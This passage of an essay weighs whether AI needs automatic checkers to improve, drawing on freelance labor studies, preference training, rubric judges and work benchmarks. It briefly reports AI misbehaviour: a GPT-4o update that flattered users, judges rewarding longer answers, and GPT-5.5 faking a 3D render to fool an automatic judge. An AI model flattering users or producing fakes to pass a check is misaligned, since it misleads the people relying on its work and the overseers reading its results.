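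Translation and routine writing were among the first paid work that language models affected. They are the strongest counterexample to the idea that AI needs a checker to advance quickly. Translators faced competition from AI earliest. Google first used the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, for machine translation in 2017, according to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*.

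### What happened to freelancers

Freelance websites show the effects of a new technology early, because clients hire for one short job at a time and can stop at any time. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in less affected occupations, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If writers' jobs had fallen by 10% and the other group's by 8%, they would have attributed only the 2-point difference to ChatGPT. The method assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without ChatGPT.

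Writers got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less. The average freelancer in the data made around $200 a month on the site, so the loss was about $10 a month. Designers and illustrators had almost identical losses after the release of two image generators. Freelancers with strong records were not protected, and the best may have lost more than the rest.

Studies that counted job advertisements found much larger effects. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes a study of 1.4 million postings from July 2021 to July 2023, in which demand for easily automated work fell by 21% compared with manual work. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) sorted postings into 116 groups of skills and found that demand for skills ChatGPT could replace, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the level otherwise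 expected. The drop was sharpest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Total demand for freelancers still grew, according to Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, and requests for chatbot and language-processing work almost tripled.

The small and large estimates can both be right. Hui and colleagues measured the work of people who already had profiles, averaged over a broad group, for only five months after the launch. When clients post fewer jobs, the drop appears sooner in a count of postings, and a broad average hides losses in narrow groups of skills.

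More recent figures suggest the decline has continued. Writing projects on Upwork fell by 32% in 2025, the largest drop of any category, according to a commercial analysis quoted by Mediabistro, a media jobs site. But eleven of the twelve main categories shrank, so AI writing tools can't explain all of the decline. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* describes the losses as concentrated in the cheapest and most transactional jobs, though the company has a commercial interest in that interpretation.

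Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, used 2.26 million Upwork contracts from 2021 to March 2026 to measure how well a worker's credentials, reputation and self-description predicted demand for that worker. In the occupations most exposed to AI, these signals lost about 7.8% of their importance relative to unexposed occupations, while price gained about 1.1%. The shift was still growing at the end of the period. Both changes are modest, and the researchers saw most of each profile only as it stood in March 2026, so they had to assume that it had changed little.

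In *AI and Freelancers*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2024) found that freelance translators got less work and earned less after ChatGPT's launch. But the pressure began earlier. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010, and found fewer translators where people used it more. Translators' share of American employment is now almost 20% below its peak, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*.

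In a survey described in The Brussels Times' *More than a third of translators see their turnover decline*, only one in three translators whose turnover fell in 2024 blamed AI, or roughly one in eight of everyone surveyed. Clients increasingly ask them to correct machine translations instead of translating from scratch, and about half of translators refuse such work.

These studies all measure demand for human workers, not the quality of AI's writing. A client who stops hiring a translator has decided that the machine translation is good enough for the price, even if it is worse than the translator's work.

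### Imitation, then preferences

Models learned to write without a checker because people had already produced so many examples. A model that has guessed the next word in millions of product descriptions has learned how they are usually written. Developers could train translation models on texts that exist in several languages, such as the proceedings of the European Parliament. The patterns are also stable, since English grammar changes little from year to year.

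A model trained only to imitate text learns to continue it, which isn't always what a user wants. Asked for a slogan for a bakery, it might continue with a request for a slogan for a florist, because its data includes lists of such requests. Developers correct this by training the model on people's preferences. First, people write good answers for the model to copy. The model then produces several answers to each of many new requests, and people rank them. Because people can't rank millions of answers, the developers use the rankings to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

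The reward model gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on people's rankings of answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger but had learned only by imitation. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT. The rankers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, far less than a checker would need, but the training worked because their disagreements partly canceled out over tens of thousands of comparisons.

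### Is a checker needed only to pass human level?

A defender of verifier's law could reply that a model can reach human level by imitation and needs a checker only to go further. Games support this. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing huge numbers of games against itself and went far beyond the best human players, as the philosopher Toby Ord recalled in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The rules of Go determine who wins, so every game produced a reliable score.

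The reply works less well for mathematics, where written examples are also plentiful. DeepSeek's model had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before its reinforcement learning began, but it still failed most contest problems at that point. Imitation got much closer to competent work in copywriting than in contest mathematics, probably because small mistakes matter less in copywriting. A raincoat description with one dull sentence can still sell raincoats, but a proof with one false step is invalid. A model that imitates well but makes occasional mistakes is therefore useful for copywriting and nearly useless for mathematics.

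"Human level" is also a vague standard here. No human copywriter can produce passable text in dozens of languages within seconds, and a client with 5,000 products to describe may care more about that than about style. The defender's version of the argument says it should be hard for models to write better than the best people, and the freelance studies don't show whether models have done so.

Another defense is that writing does have a checker, the buyer. Hui and colleagues chose writing partly because a user can paste in a text for correction and "immediately evaluate" the result. A buyer can read a 100-word product description in about half a minute, while a legal brief takes hours. The large drop in short jobs fits this idea, although errors in short jobs also tend to matter little. The fading importance of credentials fits too, since a client who can judge the work needs less evidence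 about the worker.

But a buyer who reads no Portuguese can't judge a Portuguese translation, and translation lost as much work as writing. Human judgment is also too slow to replace a checker in training, which involves many thousands of tasks. Reading 400 short product descriptions, the same number as the attempts at one theorem in the mathematics example, would take more than three hours. A buyer's quick judgment mostly determines whether people use a finished model, which matters a great deal for freelancers but affects how the model improves only indirectly.

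People also approve of answers for questionable reasons. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, analyzed 48,864 votes between pairs of AI answers. In about 17% of them, the voter chose the answer they rated worse on at least one measure. Some voters picked the friendlier answer even when it had accomplished less.

### Rubrics and model judges as rewards

To get scores faster, developers are replacing human readers' general impressions with a model judge that applies a rubric, as in the tests of legal work. Suppose a shop wants a description of a raincoat. An expert or another model writes and weights the criteria. The text must claim nothing that is missing from the data sheet (5 points), mention the waterproof rating (3 points) and appeal to hikers (2 points). The model being trained writes several descriptions, and the judge checks each one against the criteria. A description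 that meets all three earns 10 points, while one that meets the other two but invents a lifetime guarantee earns 5. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to write descriptions like the first.

Splitting a judgment into criteria helps because most readers would agree on a narrow question, such as whether a text promises a guarantee, but not on whether the text is good. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues trained a small open model on medical questions, using rubrics written by a larger model. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors, it scored roughly 30% higher than the same model trained by a judge that gave each answer only an overall mark. But a model judge also applied the criteria in the test, so part of the gain could come from traits that model judges in general score highly.

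Writing can sometimes be scored without a judge. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), Gurung and Lapata had a model write a plan for the next chapter of an existing book. A second model then estimated how likely the book's real next chapter was, with and without the plan. A plan earned a reward if it made the real chapter more likely, so the published book served as a kind of answer key. Readers preferred the trained model's chapters to the untrained model's 64.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The improvement is real but far smaller than the gains that checkers have brought in contest mathematics.

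A model picks up the tastes of the judge that trains it. Suppose a judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of a long answer by the same ratio, 60 to 40, or 1.5. A model that starts out writing long answers half the time would write them 98% of the time after ten rounds, because 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58, and odds of 58 to 1 are about 98%. Real training doesn't follow such a neat rule, but it moves in the same direction. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that longer answers accounted for much of the measured improvement from preference training in three settings.

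Human approval causes the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

### Do skills carry over?

AI may improve at writing without a checker for it if skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other tasks, an effect called transfer. *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*, an article by the investment firm Wing, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a very confident forecast on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. His main remaining uncertainty was about tasks that nobody can verify, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

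Anthropic's later and more confident account, *When AI builds itself* (2026), argues that every capability the company can measure, including "squishier" ones such as code quality, "has so far followed the same curve". Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments in research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Anthropic notes that it picked moments where the human choice was known to be poor, and that large gaps remain in choosing goals.

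A Claude model decided both what counted as success and which next step was better. Toby Ord, of Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, has raised an objection that applies here. In an interview recorded in July 2026 and summarized by Wiblin (2026), he argued that developers have trained models to produce answers that users find convincing, much like a persuasive essay. Wiblin reports him saying that as models get better at avoiding mistakes people can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer and harder to falsify instead of more accurate. Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly did the task without needing corrections, and a user who is wrongly convinced makes no corrections. The objection is weaker when the result is visible, as when Claude found the setting that was crashing thousands of training jobs and confirmed a fix.

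Ord's doubts extend to mathematics, where answers can be checked strictly. A model can settle a conjecture it is given, but that doesn't show that it can pick the interesting questions out of infinitely many true statements, or invent a new theory in which to ask them. Ord also doesn't expect intelligence to provide every job skill. Ord said that even a system that became superintelligent in a data center might resemble a brilliant new graduate who lacks the experience to run a large company.

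Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), disagreed about how far transfer will go. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thought AI companies were betting on it. Cotra gave the example of a model that, after 10 million practice runs on video games, might need only 10,000 examples of real work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. Cotra suspected that models mainly lacked a few general abilities, such as noticing their own errors and learning from few examples, and that their uneven performance might even out suddenly once they gained those abilities.

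Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected most of that learning to happen slowly, inside real organizations, and thought that progress on problems with clear answers was, if anything, making AI more uneven. In one example, a model playing rock-paper-scissors in a chat made the first move, so Narayanan could see it and win every time. The model's explanation for its losses was that Narayanan might be able to read robot minds. It had the rules right but failed to account for the players no longer moving at the same time.

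They did agree on what would settle the question. Narayanan said the most convincing evidence would be a real-world skill developed mostly in a lab, such as drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. GPT-6 Astra is excellent at mathematics but mediocre at legal research, which is weak evidence for Narayanan's view.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology expects the unevenness to last. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, an October 2025 talk, she gave several reasons, the first being that some tasks are harder to verify than others. Arranging a child's summer camps, for example, takes little intellect but offers no obvious score to train on. Other causes would remain even with a perfect checker. A model can read a whole code base, but it can't easily absorb what a university's grant manager knows about outdated guidance and whom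 to call for an exception. In some settings, people also try to trick the model. Toner thinks AI may still surpass people at most things eventually, so she and Cotra disagree mostly about the order in which abilities arrive and how long the gaps last.

### Measuring skills that seem uncheckable

The dispute is hard to settle partly because a skill may improve for years before anyone notices. In 2026 a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. In the experiment, a judge program must identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two players take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three tries.

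The models had been meeting more of the task's requirements since GPT-3.5, but almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed a pass-or-fail standard, so the ability seemed to appear all at once. An intermediate model, o3, wrote code that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that turned the two opponents into partners. The researcher argues that the task would have looked impossible to check in 2023, because the attempts were so bad that a grader could hardly have told them apart. If that is right, some "uncheckable" work is merely too hard for current models. But this was one task, with 36 attempts, and its requirements concern code whose correct behavior is known, whereas nobody has such a list of requirements for a good novel.

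Choosing which experiments to run seems closer to pure judgment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight problems from AI research, such as selecting training data. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed second model wrote all the code so that programming skill could not affect the comparison. The researchers also had 24 experts work under the same conditions and used the best expert attempt at each problem as the standard.

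Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard. For a result that took the expert 40 hours of computing, the model needed about 17. The estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to verify, with a score that usually took less than ten minutes to compute. To see how much this mattered, they hid the score on four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, and an older model fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts had been able to see their scores. Without the score, both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data similar to what it expected in the hidden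 test. The older model mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly.

The models won by combining and adapting known methods. A model-based review of 540 of their final submissions found no component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this comparison, with its 40-hour budget, is weak evidence about whether people are more original.

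*TasteVal* gave every participant a problem to solve, so it did not test how well they judge which problems are worth working on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a separate test despite the similar name, asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The answer key was the preference of experienced researchers, who discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. Researchers agree with a key of this kind about 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

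## Tests of the argument across occupations

Most people work outside mathematics, software and law, the fields that get most of the attention in arguments about AI. To test the argument across all kinds of jobs, researchers need a list of what people do in each. Many use O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that gives short descriptions of the tasks in every occupation.

Version 30.0 of O\*NET contains 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations, or about 20 per occupation, and rates each task from 1 to 5 for importance to the job. The task descriptions are brief, and the same words can describe different work. For a statistical assistant, preparing reports mostly means formatting tables of numbers, while a chief sustainability officer has to weigh evidence and the views of many interested parties. O\*NET also has no information about how well AI does any task, so each study has to add its own.

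### Scoring what AI could learn

In May 2026, Tomei and Klein Teeselink published a forecast, the RL Feasibility Index, which rates how easily developers could train a model on each of the 17,951 tasks by reinforcement learning. The 40.7% of tasks that need a physical body, such as laying floors, get zero. Every other task gets a score from 1 to 10 on each of eight dimensions. The last column shows the scores for an invented task, copying customers' orders from emails into a database.

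| Dimension | A task scores high if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | a program can check the result | 9 |
| Simulation | developers can cheaply reproduce the setting on a computer | 8 |
| Observability | all the relevant information is available in digital form | 8 |
| Variability | one case is much like the next | 7 |
| Decision depth | it takes few decisions that depend on one another | 7 |
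| Feedback | the model gets frequent and specific signals about its work | 8 |
| Tools | the model can work through text commands instead of clicking on a screen | 9 |
| Output | it leaves a finished product that a grader can inspect | 9 |

A task's index score is the average of its eight scores, rescaled so that all ones gives 0 and all tens gives 100. The example scores average 8.125, so the task gets (8.125 − 1) ÷ 9 × 100, or about 79. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by importance. If the clerk's only other task were carrying parcels, with a score of 0 and an importance of 2 against 4 for the orders, the job would score (4 × 79 + 2 × 0) ÷ 6, or about 53.

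Averaging the scores is questionable, because the task would still get 68 if nobody could check the copied orders and the verification score fell from 9 to 1. Tomei and Klein Teeselink justify equal weights by noting that a task developers can simulate but not verify is no easier to train on than one they can verify but not simulate. That seems a better reason for a formula in which a single very low score pulls down the whole result. The choice may matter less in practice, because the scores tend to rise and fall together. The index also captures little about whether data is stable over time, because its variability score reflects how much cases differ from one another rather than whether next year's cases will resemble this year's.

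Clerical and office occupations have the highest average, 49.2, followed by computing and mathematics at 47.1 and business and finance at 42.0. Construction averages 8.2. Among individual occupations, data entry is highest at 71.0, and bookkeeping and accounting clerks are at 62.3.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model did all the scoring. It had to write a justification before each score and consider methods that might plausibly exist within five years, so the index is partly its forecast about other models. The researchers had not yet compared its scores with those of human experts.

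Across all occupations, the index has a correlation of 0.88 with an older, widely used measure, which estimates whether a language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half. Most of that agreement arises because both measures score occupations such as dishwashers and stonemasons near zero. Among the 10,608 digital tasks that passed the physical test and appear in both data sets, the correlation falls to 0.15, so one measure accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the other. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists rank high on the older measure, because a language model can help with their drafting and reading, but low on the new one. Railroad conductors and gas plant operators rank low on the older measure and high on the new one, since much of their work is monitoring equipment that shows at once whether something has gone wrong.

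Tomei and Klein Teeselink built the index on the argument's own premises, so a high score for clerical work can't confirm the argument. Other data can test the index's predictions, however, and they made a first test with job advertisements from August 2021 to November 2025, comparing occupations within the same broad group before and after the release of ChatGPT. Openings fell by 2.9% for each standard deviation (about 15 points) on the index, so an occupation with a score of 45 lost about 2.9% of its openings relative to a similar one with a score of 30.

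The p-value was 0.085, so a result at least this large would occur about 8.5% of the time if there were no real effect, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The occupations moved together until late 2024 and then began to separate, which fits the period when developers started to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. But the calculation does not include the older measure, so some of the decline may reflect what models could already do without that training.

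### What experienced workers thought of AI's answers

The broadest test of what models can do comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of AI answers to O\*NET tasks for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They first had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could cut the time required by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned these into concrete assignments that contained all the necessary information, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

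People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. Sixty percent of the answers scored 7 or more, which meant that a manager would accept them without edits.

| Job group | Answers usable without edits | Average time for a person | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 600 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | 5,755 |
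| Business and finance | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | 5,925 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | 6,510 |
| Arts, design and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours | 3,955 |
| Community and social service | 61.5% | 11.2 hours | 2,015 |
| Office support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | 5,680 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 920 |

Law came last, as the argument predicts, but few of the other results fit it. Computing has the best automatic tests of any group in the table, but it did no better than management and slightly worse than arts, design and media. Repair work came first, although this result covers only the job's writing tasks.

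The argument is mainly about the speed of progress, so gains in success rates matter more than their levels. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues compared models from 2023 and 2024 with those from 2025 and found similar gains in most job groups. The "rising tide" of the title refers to such broad, gradual improvement, while a "crashing wave" would be a sudden jump from failure to success on a narrow set of tasks.

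This is the strongest evidence against the argument in any study that covers many occupations. By 2025 developers were already training models heavily on tasks with verifiable rewards. If that training had mainly helped in fields where work can be checked reliably, AI should have improved faster in computing than in management and social work, but it didn't.

The survey's design weakens this evidence, though. Each assignment had to fit in about 150 words and the answer in 700, which suits a letter to a client much better than a program that takes a person 20 hours to write. The models could not open files, run code or ask anyone a question. A programmer reading a short piece of code may also miss an error that a test would catch, and a reader of a legal memo may not notice that a cited case doesn't exist.

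Task length also explains part of the difference between groups. Across the whole survey, success fell by about 6.6 percentage points when a task took ten times as long. The average computing task took about six times as long as the average office task, which would account for roughly 5 of the 8 points between their success rates.

The law figure is also uncertain. Each person rated five answers to one assignment, so the 600 ratings come from about 120 people. Depending on how similar each person's five ratings were, chance could move the figure by 4 to 9 points in either direction, compared with a gap of about 6 points between law and computing.

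### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete projects instead of short answers. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, developed it with Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 finished projects collected from 358 freelancers on the freelancing site Upwork, including product designs, architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. Half took more than 11.5 hours, and half paid more than $200.

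An AI agent gets the client's original instructions and files. Three trained evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. Scale Labs left out projects that involved talking to the client or whose results take a long time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking. The index therefore omits some of the work that should be hardest for AI if the argument is right.

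In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for the next-best model reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

Better models account for only part of the rise up to July. The original test allowed $30 of computing per project, and the July test allowed $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. The July test also added a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

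These scores combine all kinds of work, but both organizations describe which kinds AI succeeded at. The early successes were mostly in making sound effects, logos and advertising images, separating a singer's voice from the music, writing reports, and retrieving data. By July, models could finish in minutes some digital art and programming tasks that would take a person hours, but they still failed at transcribing music and at testing a video game as it runs.

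This list fits the argument only in part. Developers can test code, and they can measure how well a model separates a voice from the music by mixing two known recordings and comparing its output with the originals. But a program can't tell whether a logo is good, and logos were among the first successes. Developers can also check music transcription, because a computer can play any written score to produce a recording with a known correct answer, yet models couldn't do the task. Karpathy's economic explanation may apply, since AI companies have little reason to train a model to transcribe music.

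The Center for AI Safety also tried to build an automatic judge, and its results show how weak the checkers are for this work. The judge, another AI agent, opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human judges, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%.

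In one project, GPT-5.5 had to make a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. It built a crude 3D model and made a good-looking picture separately with an image generator. Only a judge who opened the 3D model in the right program would notice the substitution. The automatic judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, but a developer who used it for training would risk rewarding fakes like this one.

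Even so, the best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months on work that lacked a reliable automatic checker. Either a reliable checker matters less than the argument claims, or skills from programming and other checkable work carried over to these projects.

### Employment and written-down knowledge

The evidence about codified knowledge comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses employment records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper found no widespread job loss. Employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

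By June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the other occupations, young workers' employment in the exposed ones had fallen by 19%, compared with 15% a year earlier. This gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

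To test whether the type of knowledge mattered, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 for their reliance on codified knowledge and, separately, on tacit knowledge. The instructions gave law, accounting and programming as examples of codified knowledge, and negotiation, coaching and machine repair as examples of tacit knowledge. Employment grew more slowly for young workers in occupations with above-average codified knowledge, and faster for older workers in occupations with above-average tacit knowledge.

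Both patterns fit the idea that AI replaces knowledge that people have written down and assists people who have tacit knowledge. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the link with codified knowledge for young workers was no longer statistically significant, while the link between tacit knowledge and growth for experienced workers remained.

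Controlling for education may remove part of the effect under study, because college is where people learn much of what is in books. It may also remove the effect of another event that affected graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The paper's appendix describes a measure based on the model's ratings, but the main text describes one based on required education and work experience, which would overlap with education by design.

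The wider gap between exposed and unexposed young workers has its own problems:

- **Education.** In the version of the data that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Allowing for education halved this to 9.
- **Earlier trends.** The most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the first months of the pandemic and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of the loss only undid the gain, and they came before ChatGPT.
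- **National data.** The American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, which is indistinguishable from zero. The payroll data show 13.2 points for the same period.

The survey and the payroll data show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, at 21.3 and 23.1 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers in the most exposed occupations doing much better than those in the least exposed. Part of this difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weighted its survey in 2024. The similar results in office-based industries somewhat support the argument, since much of the work there consists of applying written knowledge.

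The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research notes that other researchers in the United States and Britain have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers for jobs exposed to AI. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

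Exposure to AI, as measured by the RL Feasibility Index, is a poor guide to who loses work. The index is highest for mid-career workers, at 36.7, and somewhat lower for entry-level workers, at 33.6, yet employment fell among the youngest. A firm that needs less labor can stop hiring much more easily than it can dismiss experienced staff, so young workers can bear most of the job losses even if AI is no better at their tasks than at those of older workers.

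### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they chose different tasks. A study that includes physical work such as dishwashing will find large differences between jobs, because language models can't do that work. The MIT survey kept only tasks that a language model could help with, and compared one kind of writing with another. As with product descriptions, imitation may have been enough to produce a usable letter or plan in most occupations.

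A checker helps a model during training, and again when the trained model does a job, as the compiler and the tests did in the Bun port. The survey results can reflect only the training benefit, because each model wrote one answer and had no tests to run. Agents in the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, could open their own work, inspect it and try again.

How strictly a study grades work affects how fast AI appears to improve. Suppose a freelance project has ten parts, all of which must satisfy the client, and a model gets each part right 70% of the time. If success on each part is independent, the model completes about 3% of projects (0.7^10). If it improves to 90% on each part, it completes about 35%. A study that grades parts would show a gain of 20 percentage points, while one that grades whole projects would show a twelvefold increase. The MIT survey is closer to grading parts, which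 may be why it found gradual progress (a "tide"), while the Remote Labor Index looks more like a sudden surge (a "wave").

The newest models in the survey came out in August 2025, two months before the Remote Labor Index appeared with a best score of 2.5%. Nearly all progress on whole projects came afterward, so the survey can't show whether job groups have diverged since.

Benchmarks favor easily scored work, as Wei acknowledged, and this bias may also distort comparisons between occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts an occupation as covered if public AI benchmarks contain at least five problems on one of its tasks. By that count, benchmarks cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 21 of 51 in office work and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Office work has the highest average on the RL Feasibility Index, so benchmarks miss most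 occupations in a field where the argument predicts especially fast progress.

Epoch AI has tried to avoid this bias by testing models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch applies to people. In an earlier attempt in February 2026, AI had failed every task an Epoch researcher gave it. The tasks and scoring were different, so the two results don't measure the rate of progress. But graphic design and research planning are hard to check automatically, and models now do much of both.

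*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in the Remote Labor Index and similar tests are well defined and largely self-contained, so even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. Changes in employment can also lag behind capability because other steps in the work may not have become any faster, as happened when programmers' releases lagged behind their pull requests.

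The most direct test would combine two of these studies. The RL Feasibility Index has a public score for every O\*NET task, and the MIT survey has ratings for thousands of the same tasks. Researchers could compare tasks of similar length to see whether newer models improved more on those with high verification scores. They would also need to add models released since August 2025 and let them use tools. If gains were still about the same for checkable and uncheckable tasks, it would be hard to maintain that checkability determines where AI advances fastest.
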